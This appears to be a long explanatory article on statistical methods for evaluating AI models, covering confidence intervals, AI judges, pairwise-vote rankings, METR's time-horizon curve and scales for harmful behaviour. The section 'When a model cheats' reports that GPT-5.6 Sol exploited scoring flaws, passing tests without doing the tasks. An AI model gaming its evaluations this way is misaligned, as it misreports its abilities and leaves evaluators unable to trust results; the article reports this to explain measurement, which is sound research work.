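If each passage has *m* questions and their scores have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 17 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. Anthropic reports that on popular benchmarks the clustered standard error can be over three times the ordinary one.

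Clustered standard errors need many clusters to be accurate, however many questions the test has. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these errors were still too small on short tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own difficulty produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should, but the data were again simulated from the model this method assumes.

When two models answer the same questions, the analyst can get a narrower interval by working with the difference in their scores on each question. If the models' standard errors are SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> and their question scores have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is

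√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>).

An unpaired analysis sets *r* to zero. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing narrows the interval by 16% at a correlation of 0.3 and by 45% at 0.7. In the earlier example of two models that score 70% and 65% on the same 200 questions, the interval for the difference runs from −4 to 14 points without pairing and from −0.3 to 10.3 points with pairing.

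The same formula gives the number of questions a comparison needs. For two models near 70% accuracy with a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator needs about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. The 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond are enough to detect only differences of about 9 points or more with the same probability.

### Accuracy on a fixed benchmark and on similar questions

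*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions.

A model can have similar estimates of both but very different intervals. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always answers 100 correctly, always fails 40, and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its accuracy is 65%. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side, in percentage points.

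| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from the 60 questions on which the model's answer varies, and repeated runs shrink it toward zero. Generalised accuracy also depends on which 200 questions the designers wrote, and repeated runs can't reduce the uncertainty from that choice. Suppose σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between questions and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the average variance between runs on the same question. With *k* runs on each of *n* questions, the squared standard error is σ<sub>w</sub>²/(*kn*) for benchmark accuracy and (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²/*k*)/*n* for generalised accuracy.

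The usual formula, *s*/√*n*, suits generalised accuracy. NIST points out that it makes intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An analyst may therefore be able to tell which model did better on this test but not which is better at science.

Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models. In the simplest such model, the log-odds that a system answers a question correctly equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. The analyst estimates all of these together, then calculates generalised accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the distribution of difficulties. This average can differ noticeably from the chance of success on a question of average difficulty. If that chance is 73% and difficulty has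 a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, generalised accuracy is about 65%.

They compared this method with regression-free ones, which average the scores, on results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, followed by averages over repeated runs and then the simple average. The mixed model makes extra assumptions, including that difficulties are normally distributed, and the analyst can check some of them against the data.

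The mixed model also shows where the uncertainty comes from. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

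A mixed model can also make a difference look much more certain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The difference in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer had *p* = .046 when the analysts averaged the results for each paper, and *p* < .001 when they used a mixed model on the individual review comments. The study attributes the smaller *p*-value to greater statistical power. But the mixed model assumes that the difference between reviewers, in log-odds, is the same for every paper, so the smaller *p*-value exaggerates the evidence if that difference varies.

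Human graders also add variation. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings based on real judgements of toxic and offensive posts, then compared a model that matched the human raters with a slightly distorted copy. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect the difference in average error, far more than most datasets have. Adding ratings per item helped most when they compared average errors, while adding items helped most when they counted how many items each model won.

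### Scores from AI judges

Researchers who use a language model as a judge often compare its grades with human grades on a small sample, report high agreement, and then run ordinary significance tests on all its scores. Arawjo simulated this with judges whose errors favoured one of the conditions being compared, as happens when a judge prefers long answers and one model writes longer ones.

Because there was no true difference, a test at the 5% level should have given 5% false positives. On ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On pass/fail items, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement) still gave about 37% false positives.

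This is probably because agreement mostly reflects whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. A judge that adds 0.1 points to every answer from model B still agrees with people almost perfectly, but with enough items a test will detect that difference between the models. If the judge also makes random errors, agreement falls and the interval becomes wide enough to hide the bias. Judges without this bias gave the intended 5% error rate in Arawjo's simulations, but an evaluator can't tell from agreement alone whether a judge has it.

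An evaluator who wants to know whether people would prefer model A or model B can use prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge with a small number of human scores.

1. The judge scores both models on 1,000 items. B leads by 0.4 points on average.
2. The evaluator picks another 50 items at random from the same source, and both people and the judge score them. On these items, the judge puts B's lead 0.7 points higher than people do.
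3. Subtracting this error gives 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so A now leads by 0.3 points.
4. The interval includes the uncertainty from both sets of items. If the judge's difference has a standard deviation of 2 across items and its error has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is √(2²/1,000 + 1.5²/50) = 0.22. The interval for B's lead runs from −0.7 to 0.1.

An analyst who used only the judge's scores on the 1,000 items would have reported that B leads by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The correction works without the evaluator knowing why the judge favours B, but only if the evaluator chooses the human-scored items at random and doesn't use them to improve the judge's prompt.

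A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human scores alone. A refinement therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human scores. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge and people. With *n* human-scored items out of *N* in total, the result is about as precise as

*n*/(1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

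human scores. For 30 human scores, 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, this is 47, so the judge's work on 300 items is worth about 17 more human scores. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2.

Arawjo also tested the method on 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given the topics similar scores (*p* = 0.47 for any difference). The average score from six AI judges agreed fairly well with the raters' scores (kappa = 0.66), but a test on the judges' scores gave *p* = 0.0002 for a difference between topics. The correction, using 30 human scores per topic, gave *p* = 0.31. Across 300 random choices of which essays had human scores, the corrected analysis reported a difference 3.7% of the time, as did an analysis of the human scores alone. The judges were therefore not needed to avoid the false finding here, but they help detect real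 differences.

### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of eight models takes 28 tests. If all eight were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>28</sup>, or 76%. The tests share models and questions, so they are not independent and the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Some corrections limit the chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate. Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false positives. Suppose five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.60.

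| Correction | Rule for *m* tests at the 5% level | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| None | *p* ≤ 0.05 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p* is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and accept the *k* smallest | 3 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest *p* with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Bonferroni | *p* ≤ 0.05/*m* | 1 |

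Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, while Holm and Bonferroni limit the family-wise error rate. An analyst who plans to follow up every promising result can tolerate a few false ones and may prefer Benjamini-Hochberg, but one who will announce a single winner should control the family-wise error rate.

For comparisons of several models, Arawjo recommends less strict versions of these rules. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that if A and B differ, C can't equal both, so fewer of the remaining hypotheses can be true. The Romano-Wolf procedure resamples the data to measure how strongly the comparisons are related, and Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more items. For confidence intervals, Arawjo uses the Šidák correction, which raises the level of each interval to 0.95<sup>1/*m*</sup> for *m* comparisons, or 99.8% for 28 comparisons.

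Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix a badly calibrated interval. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets, repeatedly drawing 20 tickets from a set of 120. After a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals, one for each pair of prompts, missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of draws, far below the permitted 5%. Such cautious intervals make real differences harder to detect. With 20 tickets, the corrected comparison ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

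The analyst also has to decide which tests to include in the correction for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg to its main tests and labels the others exploratory, reporting their raw *p*-values. This division is sensible if the researchers choose the main tests before seeing the *p*-values. Otherwise, the correction no longer limits the false discovery rate.

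Trying several tests and reporting one that gives a significant result also raises the false-positive rate, as in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues. The reported *p*-value is not adjusted for the other tests.

Running several tests and reporting whichever is significant produces more false positives, especially when the tests differ greatly. With ten items, no ties and no difference between the models, the sign test is significant 2.1% of the time and the signed-rank test 4.9%. At least one of them is significant 5.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the signed-rank test alone. With ten unrelated metrics, at least one would be significant 40% of the time.

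An analyst who has already searched through several tests and chosen one result can check it on new questions. Alternatively, they can run a permutation test that repeats the entire search each time it swaps the models' scores. The share of repetitions in which the smallest *p*-value is no larger than the smallest one from the real data is a valid *p*-value for the whole search. The permutation test works only if the analyst recorded every test they tried and every choice they would have made differently with other data.

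## Results that depend on a fitted model

Some of the best-known results in AI evaluation come from fitting a model to the data rather than simply averaging scores. Chatbot ratings come from a model of how people vote, and METR's 50% time horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of different lengths. Both results depend partly on the form of the model.

### Ratings from pairwise votes

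Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

The analyst finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, using all the votes at once. Only differences between strengths matter, so Chatbot Arena fixes the rating of one reference model. It counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, but has suggested dropping ties as an alternative.

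Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a similar curve but change after every vote. If model *i* has rating *R*<sub>i</sub>, its predicted chance of beating *j* is *p* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>), so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. After the vote, the new rating is

*R*<sub>i</sub> + *k*(*S* − *p*),

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the analyst chooses *k*. The order of the votes then affects the result. Suppose two models start at 1,000 with *k* = 32, A wins the first vote and B wins the second. B finishes ahead, 1,001.5 to 998.5, although each has won once. With the votes in the opposite order, A finishes ahead. Bradley-Terry gives a tie either way.

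*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared these two methods with two others, Glicko and a Markov chain method, on the same votes. Glicko is a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a match, and a model ranks higher the more often they visit it. The study used 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena, where some models had over 30 times as many matches as others, and 2,858 from SLAM, a controlled comparison of 11 models that each had about the same number of matches.

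| | Order kept, Arena | Prediction, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 | 57% | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 | 53% | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 | 53% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 | 52% | 0.88 |

"Order kept" is measured on triples of models in which the first usually beats the second and the second usually beats the third. It is the share of these triples that the final ranking leaves in that order. "Prediction" is an F<sub>1</sub> score for predicting the number of wins in votes not used for fitting. On the Arena votes, Bradley-Terry did best on order kept and Elo did best on prediction, so the best method depends on the criterion. The correlation between the Elo and Markov chain rankings was only 0.74 on the Arena votes, compared with 0.89 on SLAM. When matches were spread evenly, all four methods mostly ranked the models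 in the same order as their plain win rates.

Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo, because its results changed a lot with *k* and its rankings stayed unstable even after averaging over 1,000 random orders of the votes. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley-Terry for the rest.

Removing a few votes can also change a ranking, even when the method stays the same. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change a Bradley-Terry ranking. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

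In both of those votes, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote pulls on a Bradley-Terry strength in proportion to *S* − *p*, as in an Elo update. The size of this pull is 0.5 for a loss to an equally strong model and 0.95 for a loss in a match that the model had a 95% chance of winning.

This is a worst-case search, and random losses of data would rarely include exactly those two votes. The result mainly shows that the two models were almost tied. In the same study, dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert voters, was much less sensitive to dropped votes. Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top-ranked model.

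### METR's 50% time horizon

METR gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually several times less.

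A reanalysis that METR carried out in March 2026 sets out the statistical model. If a task takes a person time *t*, the chance of success is

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

The analyst estimates two numbers for each AI model: *h*, the 50% time horizon, and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the formula gives 50%. Solving it for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

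*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

METR chooses *h* and β to maximise the weighted log-likelihood,

Σ *w*(*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)),

where *S* is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeeded, typically out of eight. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar ones, and the weight *w* is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times.

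The curve has only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons can't move independently. In an earlier note on the method's limitations, one of the main designers at METR points out that a model can lower its 80% horizon by improving on hard tasks it passes only 20% of the time, because the improvement flattens the curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length. The designer would prefer a more flexible curve for anyone who cares about high success rates, but thought there were too few tasks to fit one.

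The curve also hides large differences in success rate between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### How failures on short tasks raise the horizon

The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. In practice, models occasionally do, and a few such failures can change the whole curve.

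Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon fails two of 100 attempts at one-minute tasks. A curve with β = 1 predicts a failure rate of 0.14%, and a flatter curve with β = 0.6 predicts 1.9%. The results are about 30 times as probable under the flatter curve, so they pull the fit strongly toward it, even if the steeper curve describes the long tasks better.

The flatter curve gives different horizons. Most tasks in the set are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the part of the curve above 50% success. Suppose the data show a 70% success rate on four-hour tasks. Here are the horizons for two curves through that point.

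| Slope | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.3 hours | 9.3 hours |
| β = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 16.4 hours |

A flatter curve lowers the 80% value and raises the 50% value. For a weak model, however, it lowers both, because most tasks are longer than the horizon and the data determine the lower part of the curve.

METR rescored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the model's real ones, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so someone who follows only that headline number would conclude that the model had got worse. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

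An error in METR's own analysis had the same kind of effect. Until 3 March 2026, the software maximised 10 times the log-likelihood minus β<sup>2</sup>. The β<sup>2</sup> term is a regularization penalty, which analysts often use to stop a model from following noise too closely. Here it pulled β towards zero and made every curve a little too flat. When METR removed its effect, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Before the correction, AIgazine had reported an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6.

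### Other curves through the same results

The penalty was a mistake, but an analyst could also defend several curves other than METR's. The reanalysis tried these, among others:

- A common slope: one β for all the AI models, with a separate *h* for each.
- A reliability ceiling: the logistic probability multiplied by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure.
- A Cauchy curve: 1/2 + arctan(*x*)/π in place of σ(*x*). It approaches 100% much more slowly. For a one-minute task and a 12-hour horizon, with β = 1, it predicts a failure rate of 4.8% where the logistic predicts 0.14%.
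- A Weibull curve, borrowed from studies of survival, which treats failing a task like a death.
- Least squares: the same logistic or Cauchy curve, fitted by minimising squared errors. A surprising failure then costs at most 1, whereas its effect on the log-likelihood has no limit.
- LOESS, which fits a short line around each task length using the nearest half of the data.
- Isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer.

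For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon from these methods was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Compared with METR's standard curve, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Results for most other models varied less because their horizons lie further from the edge of the task set.

To see which curves predict best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining results and compared its predictions with the results on the missing family. It left out whole families because the curves would otherwise be tested on tasks similar to those they were fitted to. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures. LOESS, Weibull and most of the other logistic versions came next, with errors close to one another.

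Estimating a separate slope for each model therefore seems to add more noise than information. METR also tried pulling each slope towards the average slope, and predictions improved as the pull got stronger. The old penalty had pulled slopes towards zero, without good reason. With a common slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the published 12 hours.

This is a good but not decisive argument for the common slope. The test measures how accurate the predictions are across all the tasks, including the many short ones, and a curve could predict those well but still misplace the strongest model's 50% point.

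*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions a different assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate task difficulty and system ability together, and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for the AI systems than a 2-minute one. Fithian's time horizons also predicted held-out results better than the original ones.

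### The choice of tasks

METR published about 15% of its tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. A careful analyst might exclude them in case a developer had trained a model on them. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% in either direction for most models, but reduces it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The tasks require code that performs as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at such work. Excluding the tasks would therefore discard what look like genuine successes, although an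 analyst could have excluded them in good faith.

According to the reanalysis, the set of tasks matters more than the analysis. The published intervals support this. METR bootstraps the families, tasks and attempts, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). All the alternative horizons in this section so far fall inside that range.

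The choice of method still matters, even with an interval this wide. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so the standard analysis may overestimate them, and the interval doesn't correct for that. The bootstrap also can't show what would happen with kinds of task that METR never included, such as tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Errors in the human times

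The curve treats the human time for each task as exact. METR gets most of these times by paying skilled people to do the tasks and averaging the times of the successful attempts, and it estimates the rest. The reanalysis found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about 3 of the true time, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

Such errors matter most for the longest tasks. A task is more likely to be among the longest if someone overestimated how long it takes, so the longest times in the data are probably too long on average. A model that passes these tasks gets too much credit. METR first tried capping every time at 8 hours, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

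It then used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). An analyst can't remove the errors from the data but can add more and see how the results change.

1. METR estimated the size of the errors. On a log scale, the standard deviation was 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an estimate.
2. It added random errors to the times, with a variance λ times that of the existing errors, and refitted the curve. It did this 200 times for each value of λ.
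3. It fitted the formula exp(*c*λ) to the ratio between the new horizon and the original one.
4. It set λ to −1, which corresponds to taking the existing errors away. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−*c*).

For Opus 4.6, the trend implied that doubling the variance of the errors would multiply the 50% horizon by about 1.57. Removing them should therefore divide it by 1.57, which turns 12 hours into 7 hours 38 minutes. The table shows the correction for several curves. (The uncorrected values are calculated from METR's corrected values and rounded percentage changes.)

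| Curve | 50%, uncorrected | 50%, corrected | 80%, uncorrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 70 min | 76 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 77 min | 85 min |
| Common slope | 8.3 h | 7.9 h | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 68 min | 74 min |

The four 50% horizons are much closer together after the correction. This suggests that errors in the human times caused much of the disagreement between the curves, and that the common slope was already less sensitive to those errors.

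The corrected values are very uncertain. In the simulations with twice the variance, the effect on the 50% horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The method also extends a trend into a region where no data can exist. For LOESS, it gave no 50% horizon because some of the noisy curves never crossed 50%. METR puts the likely reduction for the logistic curve at 25–40% but warns against relying on the exact numbers.

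Other choices about human times have the opposite effect. METR averages with the geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. The arithmetic mean would be 2.5 hours, and METR's designer estimates that using it would lengthen the average task by about 25%.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But a failure after five hours might mean that the task takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included failed attempts and got horizons 28–47% higher. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, so neither is a safe reason to prefer a lower or a higher horizon than the published one.

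### When a model cheats

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. Some models exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by passing the test without doing the task. METR uses both software and human reviewers to check for this, and according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts such attempts as failures.

This rule greatly affected the June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same standard setup. R&D World gives the results under three rules.

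| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it could not have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them removes attempts at several of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model's horizon. The remaining attempts provide little information about where success falls to 50%, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

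The two larger values also lie well beyond the longest task in the set, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest at least has a clear meaning, since it measures how the model does when cheating gets no credit. But the model might have done much better if it had kept to the rules.

### The growth trend

Forecasters mostly use METR's results to see how quickly the horizon has grown from one generation of models to the next. The analyst plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line.

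In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task set, which increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time depended on where the trend line started. The last two columns show what each line implies, including how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, a month of working time.

| First year | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours |
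|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.4 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 0.9 years |

The last row suits an analyst who believes progress sped up around 2024, and the first suits one who regards recent results as noise around a steady trend. The data can't fully settle which view is right, because the apparent acceleration depends on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. Lee suggests the acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

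The other choices in this section affect the trend much less than they affect individual horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's designer regards the slope, rather than any particular model's horizon, as the main result.

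This protection fails if the error grows with task length. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. Suppose these estimates are twice as long as they should be, while the times for short tasks are right. Then one of the roughly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026 would not be real, and the true doubling time would be about 101 days instead of 89. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR's more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, but couldn't test it because METR had not released the necessary data.

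Fithian's result suggests that a steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress in ability, for the same reason that equal gains in accuracy needn't be equally large improvements. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 for o1, but mostly across the range in which longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Another tenfold rise, from 40 minutes, would take much more improvement.

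Forecasts also depend on the shape of the trend beyond the data. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But growth could speed up later. METR's designer cites a forecasting model from the group AI Futures in which the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on one setting for this acceleration.

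### Critics and a new set of tasks

Many critics accept METR's calculations but doubt that the horizon means what readers take it to mean. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar, and that a graph built on it doesn't address reliability. He wants results at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon aren't necessarily safe to hand over to it. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, and if even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero. The 80% horizon doesn't answer Marcus's objection, since it comes from the same two-parameter curve.

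Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased group. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the graph with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that models handle far shorter tasks in real work than the graph shows. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

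Horizons on tidy test tasks and on real work are different quantities. Naam's evidence therefore seriously weakens predictions of research automation based on the graph, but it doesn't show that METR fitted the wrong curve. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

The task set was also running out of hard tasks. By its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged set nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published a revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the revision adds much longer and more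 open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

Adding longer tasks should make the time horizons of strong models depend less on the choice of curve, because the data will again include tasks that these models usually fail. It may also make the human times less accurate, because paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive, and the estimates used instead are noisier than timed attempts.

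The revision also covers work that requires judgement, where the models did less well. In one exercise, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful.

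## Choosing a scale for harmful behaviour

Harmful behaviour has no natural unit, unlike a time horizon, which is measured in the minutes or hours people take to finish tasks. An analyst can count failures per attempt, per prompt or per user, and the failures differ enormously in how much harm they could do. They are also rare, so a handful of responses can determine the result of a comparison.

A rate can differ severalfold in the same data depending on what is counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of users active in a given week. The same problem arises when measuring the model's failures rather than users' behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers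 sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts (1.2%) drew at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per response could be anything from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to nearly 1.2%, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the responses to those four prompts were harmful.

Most benchmarks also treat all failures as equal. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and the designers of only 14 justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as safety engineers do, by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity, which requires choosing a scale for each.

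### Differences and ratios

Suppose that one developer cuts the rate of harmful responses from 20% to 10%, and another cuts it from 2% to 0.5%.

| | From 20% to 10% | From 2% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 10 | 1.5 |
| New harmful rate ÷ old harmful rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New safe rate ÷ old safe rate | 1.125 | 1.015 |
| Harmful responses avoided per million requests | 100,000 | 15,000 |

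The first developer achieved the larger absolute reduction in harmful responses, while the second achieved the larger relative reduction. The first developer also achieved the larger relative increase in safe responses, so an analyst who reports a "relative improvement" has to say whether it is relative to the rate of harmful responses or of safe ones.

As with accuracy, the difference suits someone who wants to know how many harmful responses the change prevents. The ratio can be more useful when the test is much harder than ordinary use. If every failure rate in ordinary use were one hundredth of the test rate, the first developer's reduction in failures would shrink to 0.1 points, but the ratio would still be 0.5.

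Real rates may not be proportional to test rates, though. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 on conversations chosen to be difficult, and also estimated its effect in real traffic. The table shows the share of test responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. (The reductions on the test are calculated from these shares.)

| Topic | Before | After | Reduction on the test | Reduction in real traffic |
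|---|---|---|---|---|
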